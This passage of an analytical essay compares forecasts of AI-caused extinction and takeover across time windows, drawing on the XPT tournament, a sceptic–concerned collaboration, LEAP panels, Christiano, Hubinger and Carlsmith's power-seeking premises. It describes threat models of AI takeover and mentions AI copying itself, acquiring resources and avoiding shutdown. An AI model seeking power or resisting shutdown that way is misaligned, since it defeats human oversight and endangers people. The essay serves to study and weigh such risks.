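| All of it spread over 2065 to 2075 | 0% | 5% | 10% |

We couldn't recover the first column from the last alone. Interpolating between two stated dates is safer because the inclusion rule sets a lower and an upper limit, though these can be far apart. The XPT experts' figure for extinction by 2040 must lie between their 0.02% for 2030 and their 1.1% for 2050. A constant hazard between those dates gives about 0.6%, but the figure would be near 1.1% if the hazard peaked sharply in the late 2030s and near 0.02% if it peaked sharply in the late 2040s.

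Someone can also expect the risk to peak sharply and still have a flat hazard curve, because she doesn't know when the peak will come. If she thinks the dangerous year is equally likely to be any year this century, her cumulative probability of catastrophe will rise almost evenly. A constant hazard may then be a reasonable summary of her uncertainty about timing, even though she doesn't think the actual risk is constant. Once she learns roughly when advanced AI will arrive, she can no longer use a constant hazard to convert between windows.

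Even people who follow AI closely disagree a lot about that timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two researchers discuss an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put the chance of one before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Suppose both thought such an explosion had a one in five chance of leading straight to a takeover. They would then put the chance of a takeover by this route before 2029 at about 4% and more than 10% respectively, even though they agreed on how dangerous an explosion would be.

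The XPT's follow-up survey is one of the few sources on risk after the expected peak. It asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 1% and 3%, and the experts' were 6% and 7%. Someone who held the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of extinction in the 22nd century, if humanity survives to 2100, at (3 − 1)/(100 − 1), or about 2%. Someone who held the experts' figures would put it at (7 − 6)/(100 − 6), or about 1%. So the experts were six times as worried as the superforecasters about this century but appear less worried about the next. A single percentage point among 23 experts is weak evidence, and the question didn't require AI to be the cause of extinction. But the pattern is consistent with the experts expecting a dangerous transition followed by relative safety, and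 the superforecasters expecting a slower danger that lasts.

### When the clock starts

An estimate "by 2070" covered 49 years in 2021 and covers 44 in 2026. The missing five years have passed without a catastrophe, and a consistent forecaster has to take that into account. If she originally gave probability P to the whole window and q to the part that has now passed, her new figure is

(P − q) / (1 − q).

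Suppose a forecaster in 2021 gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and none has happened by 2026. If she assumed a constant hazard, about 0.5 of her 5 percentage points covered the first five years, and her estimate for the remaining years is now 4.5%. If she expected no danger before 2026, it is still 5%. If she assigned 2 of the 5 points to those first five years, it falls to 3/98, or 3.1%.

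Years without a catastrophe can never, by themselves, raise the probability of one by a fixed end date. A forecaster who gave 5% by 2070 in 2021 and still gives 5% in 2026 now considers each remaining year slightly riskier than she did before, unless she originally expected no risk in the first five. Carlsmith's move from 5% to above 10% must have come from something other than the passage of time. By contrast, the probability for a rolling window, such as "within the next 50 years", stays the same each time she repeats the forecast if the hazard is constant.

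Correcting for the years already survived barely changes most of the long-range estimates. The XPT experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at only 0.02%, so surviving to 2026 takes almost nothing off their 3% for 2100. What people have learned about AI since 2022 matters far more than having survived so far.

### Whether or when: the 2023 collaboration

If forecasters disagree mainly about when the danger will come, their estimates should converge over a long enough window. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation for disagreement, among others, in its April and May 2023 project.

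The organisers chose 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

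Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarise each other's views. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds by 2030. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions based on these ideas, and about an hour on each of four.

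Their forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 barely moved:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher figure than the most worried sceptic. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, which changed the endpoint more than the participant's view of the risk. Since the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how divided the field is as a whole, though comparing the groups is useful for finding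 out what such people disagree about.

The sceptics and the concerned participants don't disagree much about the next few years, or at least not in a way that events up to 2030 would settle. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5. Most of that narrowing would come from the concerned participants lowering their estimates if the answer was no. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1% if the answer was yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance.

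The groups seem to converge in their thousand-year forecasts, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute says the concerned group concentrated their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* leads with this result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the long run.

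At a constant hazard rate, the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 would become about 1.5% over a thousand years, a twentieth of the 30% they gave. The concerned group's 20% would become 94%, more than twice the 40% they gave. If the short and long forecasts had been about the same event, the concerned group's hazard would have to fall from 0.29% a year before 2100 to 0.03% a year afterwards, while the sceptics' would have to rise from 0.0016% to 0.04%. The two groups would then see the centuries after 2100 as about equally dangerous, and nearly all of their disagreement would be about the risk before 2100.

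But the forecasts weren't about the same event. The thousand-year question also counted drastic falls in population and wellbeing. The groups were already much closer on such outcomes for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
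| Wellbeing falls below 4 out of 10 because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |

The two groups' medians were within a factor of ten of each other on every outcome except extinction, and the sceptics were more worried than the other group about misuse making people miserable. Some of the sceptics' 30% must therefore come from counting bad futures that people survive. Counting those futures would have narrowed the gap even if the deadline had stayed at 2100.

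Separate evidence suggests that timing matters too. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups disagree about what happens after powerful AI arrives, which the project defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They had similar expectations about its arrival, with the sceptics giving it a 90% chance by 2100 and the concerned group 88%. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. As a group, they tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

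Part of the gap is about timing, but the 40% and 30% figures make that part look bigger than the evidence supports. Measuring it properly would require comparing the groups' forecasts for extinction alone at several dates. The groups would be disagreeing about when extinction will happen if their figures over a thousand years were close, and about whether it will happen if the sceptics' figure stayed far below the concerned group's. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the study. Its subtitle refers to the limits of this kind of collaboration, which seems fair because the participants' views changed so little.

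### The short windows of 2026

In late 2026 some well-known researchers began to give substantial probabilities for windows of ten years, three years and even one year. The inclusion rule makes these estimates easier than most to compare with estimates for 2100, because a high probability for a short window sets a high minimum for every longer window that contains it.

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's central claim. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade".

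Whatever they assume about hazard rates, anyone who believes this must also give more than 10% to extinction from AI by 2070 and by 2100, and to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by those dates. Hubinger's figure for 2100 is therefore more than three times the XPT experts' median of 3%, even before he adds any risk from after 2036. Likewise, the superforecasters gave 0.38% for 2100 and could not consistently have given more for 2036, so Hubinger's figure for 2036 is at least 26 times theirs. The forecasts were made four years apart, however, and after such rapid AI progress some superforecasters would surely give a higher number now.

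Inferring more than the minimum is risky. With a constant hazard, Hubinger's 10% in ten years becomes 54% by 2100. He hasn't given that figure, and his reasons suggest that the hazard is far from constant. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. That suggests that the risk in the first year is below the 1% or so implied by a constant hazard, that it peaks within the decade, and that its level afterwards is unknown.

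Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke about takeover rather than extinction. He told a Toronto audience in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to Wells (2026, *Driverless*), he meant that a takeover in that period is "something like a coin flip" if AI development goes on as fast as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower because he hoped governments would step in, but said the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

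A few days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he called the risk of takeover over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figure as "about 10%", a natural reading but more precise than what he said. On a logarithmic scale, any risk above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%.

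The 10% and the coin flip don't belong on one curve, because they cover different windows and only the coin flip is conditional on development at full speed. Under that condition, a 50% risk over three years works out to about 21% a year at a constant hazard, which fits "significantly more than 10%" quite well. Without that condition, a 10% risk in the first year would become 27% over three years if the hazard stayed the same. Christiano probably expects the hazard to rise, since he said that much of the three-year risk is "further out".

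| Statement | Minimum by 2100 | By 2100 with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: extinction from AI within ten years, above 10% | Above 10% | Above 54% |
| Christiano: takeover within one year, about 10% | About 10% | 99.96% |
| Christiano: takeover within three years at full speed, about 50% | About 50%, at full speed | Practically 100% |

The last column shows how poorly the formula works for a short window near an expected peak in risk. Someone who thinks the danger is concentrated in the next few years could give a 10% risk of takeover for 2027 and not much more for the whole century, but applying that 10% to every year until 2100 would make takeover almost certain.

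In 2023 Christiano gave a 22% probability of an AI takeover, with no deadline. The probability with no deadline must be at least as high as the probability within three years, so if his current three-year figure is above 22% without the full-speed condition, he now thinks a takeover is more likely overall, not just likely to happen sooner. He doesn't give that figure, and his 10% for one year is compatible with either possibility.

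Christiano also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. This estimate covers the rest of each listener's life. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so for an AI accident to be more likely, a listener's chance of dying from one would have to exceed about 20%. At that level, cancer would cause a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%. In his subheading, Wells attributes to Christiano the claim that AI will "probably kill most of us", which would require a chance above 50% and is stronger than the remarks he quotes.

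None of Christiano's figures sets a minimum for the probability of extinction, because people could survive a takeover. He thought a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, and would end human self-determination even if it didn't.

Short windows also go out of date much faster than long ones. Suppose that in November 2026 someone gives AI takeover a 20% chance within one year and a 50% chance within three. If no takeover has happened by November 2027 and she has learned nothing else, her probability for the remaining two years should be (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 37.5%. Anyone who still quotes her 50% figure for late 2029 would then overstate her estimate by 12.5 points.

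## Estimates that assume advanced AI arrives or that no one acts

Some forecasters estimate how likely a catastrophe is once advanced AI exists, without predicting when that will be. Others estimate how likely one is if nobody tries to prevent it. To compare either kind of estimate with a probability of catastrophe by 2100, we also need an estimate of when advanced AI will arrive or how much people will do to prevent a catastrophe, and often the only one available comes from a different forecaster.

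### From arrival to a date

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of catastrophe by a date T. For each year t before T, she needs the chance that advanced AI arrives in that year, and the chance that a catastrophe then follows before T. Adding up the years gives

The probability of catastrophe by date T is the sum of two parts. The first part covers catastrophes that follow the arrival of advanced AI. For each period up to T, it multiplies the probability that advanced AI arrives in that period by the probability that, given that arrival, catastrophe follows by T, and then adds up the results. The second part is the probability that catastrophe happens by T without advanced AI having arrived first.

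The last term covers disasters caused by weaker AI. In this example T is 2100, only three arrival dates are possible, and the forecaster spreads a 20% risk evenly over the ten years after arrival:

| Arrival | Chance | Risk by 2100, given that arrival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 2070 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 2095 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Not by 2100 | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 14.2% |

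Multiplying her 20% by the 80% chance of arrival would give 16%. That is too high because if advanced AI arrives in 2095, only half of the dangerous decade that follows falls within the century. The error can be larger for nearer dates. For 2075, ignoring the risk if advanced AI hasn't arrived, multiplying gives 12%, while the full sum gives 9%.

### The XPT follow-up survey

Between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament had ended, the XPT's organisers asked participants about extinction again, this time assuming that advanced AI arrives by 2070. Participants answered alone and had no reward for accuracy. Hadshar reports these medians, next to the tournament forecasts of the same people:

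| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

"AGI" here meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. "Transformative AI" meant that world GDP in some year exceeds its previous record by more than 15%.

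The first two rows limit how likely a consistent forecaster can think AGI is. Extinction after AGI arrives by 2070 is one of the ways extinction can happen by 2100, so its probability can't exceed the total:

P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070) ≤ P(extinction by 2100).

The superforecasters' estimates imply at most about a 23% chance of AGI by 2070 (0.225% divided by 1%). The experts' estimates imply at most a 33% chance (2% divided by 6%).

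Both groups' estimates pass this test. In a companion post on timelines, Hadshar reports that the superforecasters in the follow-up survey gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and the AI experts gave it 20%. For the superforecasters, a 13% chance of AGI multiplied by a 1% risk of extinction if it arrives accounts for 0.13 of the 0.225 percentage points of total risk. The remaining 0.095 points would have to come from the 87% of cases without AGI by 2070, which makes the risk in those cases about 0.1%. The same calculation for the experts gives about 1%. Extinction this century would then be about nine times as likely with AGI by 2070 as without it for the superforecasters, and about six times as likely for the experts.

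The tournament itself asked a different AGI question, which was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and the answers exceed the caps. Among those who also took the follow-up survey, the superforecasters' medians were 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A straight line between those points gives about 43% by 2070, nearly twice the cap. The five AI experts who answered gave 46% and 87%, or about 62% by 2070 on the same basis. The answers are probably higher because Bostrom might call a system AGI long before it could replace all human labour. The caps apply only to AGI as the follow-up survey defined it.

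They are also only a rough check, because they divide one median by another. Take three forecasters who are each perfectly consistent and see no risk without AGI:

| Forecaster | AGI by 2070 | Extinction, given AGI | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 0.2% |

The medians suggest that AGI can't be more than 10% likely, but the median forecast for AGI is 50%.

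A bigger doubt is that the follow-up question, unlike the tournament's, didn't require AI to be the cause of extinction. The superforecasters' median answer to it was 1%, the same as their tournament median for extinction from any cause by 2100. Read literally, their answers could mean that AGI leaves the total risk unchanged. Most of them probably had AI in mind, since the question began with AGI. But if only half of their 1% was for extinction caused by AI, the cap on the probability of AGI by 2070 rises to 45%. Hadshar's summary that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecasts when they assume AGI also assumes that both questions are about the same event.

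Under the AGI condition, the experts seemed less worried than the superforecasters about the 22nd century. But under the transformative AI condition, both groups' median forecasts to 2200 imply a risk of about 2% for that century, which weakens the evidence that experts expect a safer period after the transition. The experts' figure for 2100 is lower under this condition, 3% instead of 6%. This may be because the condition is met only after an economic boom, so it excludes any catastrophe that happens before the boom.

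We can combine conditional forecasts with newer estimates of when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that AI has improved faster on benchmarks than XPT participants expected, so their 2022 arrival forecasts are out of date. In 2026 the superforecasters on its LEAP panel gave AGI at least a 40% chance of arriving by 2047, though their definition covers only non-physical work. At the old 1% risk given AGI, a 40% chance of arrival alone contributes 0.4 percentage points, almost twice the entire 0.225%. The superforecasters may also have changed their minds about the 1%.

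### Slow and rapid progress

The LEAP survey of May and June 2026, which also produced the estimates of AI's share of catastrophic risk, used a different kind of condition. Instead of assuming that AGI arrives, panel members assumed a pace of progress up to 2030. The experts' medians for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity were:

| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
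|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

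Nobody can turn these rows into a single forecast without knowing how likely each scenario is. There is also a moderate scenario in the institute's usual set, so the full sum for 2100 is

P(slow) × 2% + P(moderate) × m + P(rapid) × 10%,

where m is the risk under moderate progress. The institute's summary gives no value for m, though it presumably lies between 2% and 10%.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked a separate panel of economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public how likely the same three kinds of progress were. The economists' averages were 38.6% for slow, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. With those weights, the overall risk by 2100 is between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on m. The superforecasters' weights of 45.0% for slow and 12.6% for rapid give almost the same range. But the panel wasn't asked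 about catastrophe, and its forecasts date from between October 2025 and February 2026. Anyone who has since come to expect rapid progress would calculate a higher overall risk.

LEAP's first report seemed to offer a more convenient weight, since it said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out, nobody had asked the experts for that probability. The question was what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress when asked in 2030. Suppose a forecaster expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and 20% to choose it if it isn't. If she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, she should predict that

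23% × 90% + 77% × 20% ≈ 36%

of the panel will choose it. Working backwards under the same assumptions, a predicted share of 23% implies only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. That choice matters for the merged forecast, because rapid progress contributes 2.3 percentage points of risk by 2100 at a weight of 23% but only 0.4 at a weight of 4%.

The institute corrected its wording after titotal's criticism. It defended the question itself, arguing that forecasters can be scored against a count of the panel's future votes, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress has been. titotal suspects that many respondents misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the 23% mixes answers to two different questions, and no formula can separate them.

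Even with reliable weights, the gap between 2% and 10% wouldn't measure how much risk a government could prevent by slowing AI down. Karger and colleagues similarly note of their employment forecasts that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from slower ones in more than AI. Progress could also be slow up to 2030 and speed up later in the century. Some of the 2% must come from futures in which AI is unimpressive in 2030 and extremely powerful by 2060.

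### Putting a date on Christiano's 20%

Christiano gives a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI. Putting calendar dates on that estimate requires a forecast of when such AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, the median arrival year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

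The 20% could be the chance that most people die within ten years if somebody builds powerful AI. It could also be the overall chance that somebody builds it and most people then die, which already includes the possibility that it never arrives. The two readings agree if powerful AI is certain to come eventually. But if it has only LEAP's 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and never arrives after that, the second reading implies a risk given arrival of 20/80, or 25%.

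The table assumes that the probability of AGI arriving is spread evenly between LEAP's dates and that the deaths are equally likely in each of the ten years after it arrives. It leaves out any mass death before AGI.

| By | AGI has arrived | Most people have died, first reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 40% | 6% | 6–8% |
| 2070 | 63% | 12% | 12–15% |
| 2100 | 80% | 15% | 15–19% |

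These figures combine one person's 2023 view of the danger with a panel's 2026 view of the timing, and may not match what anybody believes. The two sources also define advanced AI differently. LEAP's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Christiano's powerful AI makes human labour obsolete, including physical labour, so his ten-year period would probably start later.

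His own expectations about timing seem to have a larger effect in the opposite direction. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. In his 2023 answers, most people die in half of all takeovers. Together, these figures suggest a risk of around 5% that most people die as a result of a takeover in the next year alone, whereas the conversion gives at most 4% or 5% for the whole period to 2039. Christiano would presumably consider the 2050 row far too low.

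The 80% in LEAP's question is the chance that most panel members will *agree* that AGI exists. If the first AGI killed most people soon after it arrived, the panel might not survive to vote, so a forecaster who read the question literally would leave some of the most dangerous arrivals out of the 80%.

### Does the danger depend on when AI arrives?

The conversion of Christiano's figure used the same risk for every arrival date, but forecasters who have considered how timing affects risk tend to think an early arrival is more dangerous. In *Forecasting thread* (September 2022), a forecaster posting as elifland gave a separate risk of existential catastrophe for each period in which AGI might arrive. The table's last column shows forecasts from Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), a set of questions that grew out of the thread.

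| AGI arrives | Chance (elifland) | Risk (elifland) | Contribution | Risk (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 50% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 16% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% | |

The total matched elifland's earlier overall estimate of about 50%. The risks elifland gives fall only slightly with later arrival dates, so a flat 50% is close to the estimate for any date. The Metaculus forecasts fall by more than two thirds. Combined with elifland's arrival dates, they give a total of about 22%, and with LEAP's they give an average risk of about 19% for AGI that arrives this century. Metaculus' figure for the period that includes 2029 is more than twice that average, so the average would understate the forecast risk if AGI were known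 to arrive that year.

Neither source is strong evidence for a particular slope. A reader asked elifland which definition of AGI the thread used and got no answer there. The Metaculus questions won't resolve until 2125, and no one would be left to reward a correct forecast of extinction. But both sources show that risk given AGI can depend on when AGI is expected, so two people with the same figure for "AGI by 2070" may be assuming it arrives in quite different decades.

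elifland's reasons explain the gentle slope. The 50% chance of success consisted of three parts:

- 10% for worlds where making AI safe turns out not to be very hard, so timing matters little;
- 20% for worlds where researchers succeed mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs;
- 20% for worlds where governments and companies also slow down and buy time to study systems that are useful but not yet too dangerous.

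More time probably helps most in the second case, because the field of AI safety can grow. Even there, elifland wasn't sure how much it helps, since a later arrival could mean less time spent working with strong systems. In the third case, more time could hurt because companies that care less about safety might be in the lead by then, although a longer wait would probably also bring more warning incidents.

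Such a table is not enough to decide whether to delay AGI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines which arrival date would minimise total existential risk, meaning the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time. A later date could lower the risk from AI and still raise the total, because other dangers continue while humanity waits.

On elifland's figures, delaying AGI from about 2035 to about 2050 lowers the risk from 55% to 50%. Suppose other causes have a chance r of ending civilisation during those 15 years, and that safely built AGI would remove those other risks. The total risk with the delay is then r + (1 − r) × 50%, which reaches 55% only if r is 10%. That is ten times the chance the XPT superforecasters gave to extinction from every cause by 2100, so on these numbers the delay is worth it. This assumes that the delay itself makes AI safer.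 Part of the difference may instead be because early AGI would be a sign that powerful AI is easy to build and hard to control, which a delay wouldn't change.

### The Future Fund's 15%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making body that has since closed, offered $500,000 prizes for analyses that would substantially change its views on AI. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, the fund estimated a 15% chance that humanity will lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential. An argument that moved this estimate to 7% or 35% could win a prize. The fund also estimated a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by the start of 2043 and a 60% chance that it would arrive by the start of 2100.

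It gave no chance for 2070, which anyone who wants to remove the condition needs. For the XPT comparison, Hadshar assumed that the probability of AGI rises in a straight line from 2043 to 2100. The year 2070 is 27 years into that 57-year period, so

P(AGI by 2070) = 20% + 40% × 27/57 ≈ 39%,

and 39% × 15% ≈ 5.8%. The same method turns the lower prize thresholds, which were 7% for the risk and 10% and 30% for the arrival of AGI, into 1.4%.

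The straight-line assumption makes little difference here. Assuming instead a constant yearly chance of arrival between 2043 and 2100 gives 6.4%. Whatever the shape of the curve, the probability of AGI by 2070 must be between 20% and 60%, so the converted figure is between 3% and 9%.

The date attached to the result is more misleading, because the Future Fund's condition sets a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe. The 5.8% is the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe at some point, but Hadshar lists it as a forecast for 2070. If a catastrophe were equally likely at any time in the ten years after AGI arrived, the chance of one by 2070 would be about 5.3%. It would be much lower if humanity lost its potential gradually over several decades.

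Open Philanthropy later ran a smaller contest with nearly the same question. It used "AGI" to mean something like AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrives by 2070. The group also gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no catastrophe happens before AI is capable of causing one. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader compared that 25% with the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for the death of a tenth of humanity and asked what to make of the gap. The reply was that the two are hard to compare directly, but the difference is large enough to suggest a real disagreement.

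The condition about earlier catastrophes explains almost none of the gap. If Samotsvety saw a 5% chance of such a catastrophe, removing the condition would lower its 25% only to about 24%. The two groups probably disagree more about how dangerous AGI is than about when it will come. According to Hadshar, Samotsvety gave AGI a 63% chance by 2050, about five times the superforecasters' 13% by 2070. If AGI arrives by 2070, Samotsvety put the chance of existential catastrophe at 38%, while the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%. Part of that second gap exists because existential catastrophe includes outcomes that people survive, and Samotsvety's AGI only had to pass a demanding Turing test. But the difference in risk after AGI would still be larger than the difference in arrival unless no more than about one in eight of Samotsvety's existential catastrophes involved extinction.

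### If nobody tries to prevent it

Christiano's 22% for AI takeover takes into account that people will do their best to avoid one. When a reader asked what would happen without such efforts, he first said 50%, then clarified that this was for takeover by AI that humans build, for which his usual estimate was 15% rather than 22%. On his numbers, the efforts he expects therefore reduce the probability of such a takeover by 70%, from 50% to 15%. The mitigation scenario in the Delphi study made less difference, roughly halving the probability of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI.

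An overall estimate can't show how much depends on effort. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk of takeover at 20%, and both think there is an 80% chance that the world responds adequately:

| | Risk if the response is adequate | Risk if it is inadequate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 19% | 24% | 20% |
| Second forecaster | 2.5% | 90% | 20% |

If a new treaty raised the chance of an adequate response to 90%, the first forecaster's estimate would fall to 19.5% and the second's to about 11%. They would therefore value the treaty very differently, even though they agree about the overall risk without it.

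The reader who had asked about a world without effort estimated the risk in that world at above 95%. This reader thought that building transformative AI is somewhat easier than making it safe, so things will go badly unless society changes radically. Christiano thought the difference between 95% and his own 50% was a real disagreement. He had little idea how hard it would be to avoid takeover, and no argument had persuaded him that takeover was a strong default.

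But they may have had different conditions in mind. The reader later explained that the 95% assumed that whatever people try is insufficient for the actual size of the risk, not that nobody does anything. That is close to assuming the catastrophe, since insufficient measures would prevent a takeover only by luck. A very high number under this condition is therefore little evidence of how hard the problem is. The reader's beliefs about the difficulty mostly affect the other half of the calculation, the chance that governments and companies do enough, which the reader found much harder to estimate.

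Christiano's condition also has problems, as he acknowledged. The figure depends on how long "no effort" lasts. If it continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover would be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. He found it hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation, called the ambiguity serious, and doubted that a world without any effort was a fully coherent idea.

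In the part of his scenario that he described, developers would sell AI to police forces and armies, which would use it to enforce the law and win wars against rivals with their own AI, but governments would pass no new laws against AI. He also thought the problem might be easy enough for companies to solve because they want a good product and some of their employees are worried. It isn't clear whether this work by companies counts as effort. If it doesn't, his 50% already includes some protection. If it does, the forecaster has to imagine companies that release AI without checking whether it does what customers want, and should probably give a figure above 50%.

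## Matching the steps of different decompositions

Some forecasters split the path to catastrophe into steps or scenarios, assign each a probability, and combine the results. Comparing two of these estimates, called decompositions, shows where the forecasters disagree, if they split the path the same way. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is a well-documented example, and about a dozen reviewers and a panel of superforecasters have given their own probabilities for his steps.

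### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Each premise has a 2070 deadline and assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
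|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Harmful power-seeking: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
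| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last two premises define the endpoint. The premises about alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking limit the cause to AI that seeks power because something is wrong with its objectives.

Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound, because AI could disempower humanity without all six premises being true. Somebody might build highly capable systems out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak, or less capable systems might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but the total would still leave out people misusing AI, misaligned AI that ruins the future without seeking power, and everything after 2070. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product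 ranged from about 1% to 40%.

Dividing out the first premise gives

5.1% / 65% ≈ 7.9%,

his chance of catastrophe by 2070 if such systems become feasible by then. It would be a mistake to read this as his chance given AGI. The superforecasters who later reviewed the report gave these systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, but gave AGI only 40%. The 7.9% also keeps the 2070 deadline for the catastrophe itself, which the Future Fund's 15% does not.

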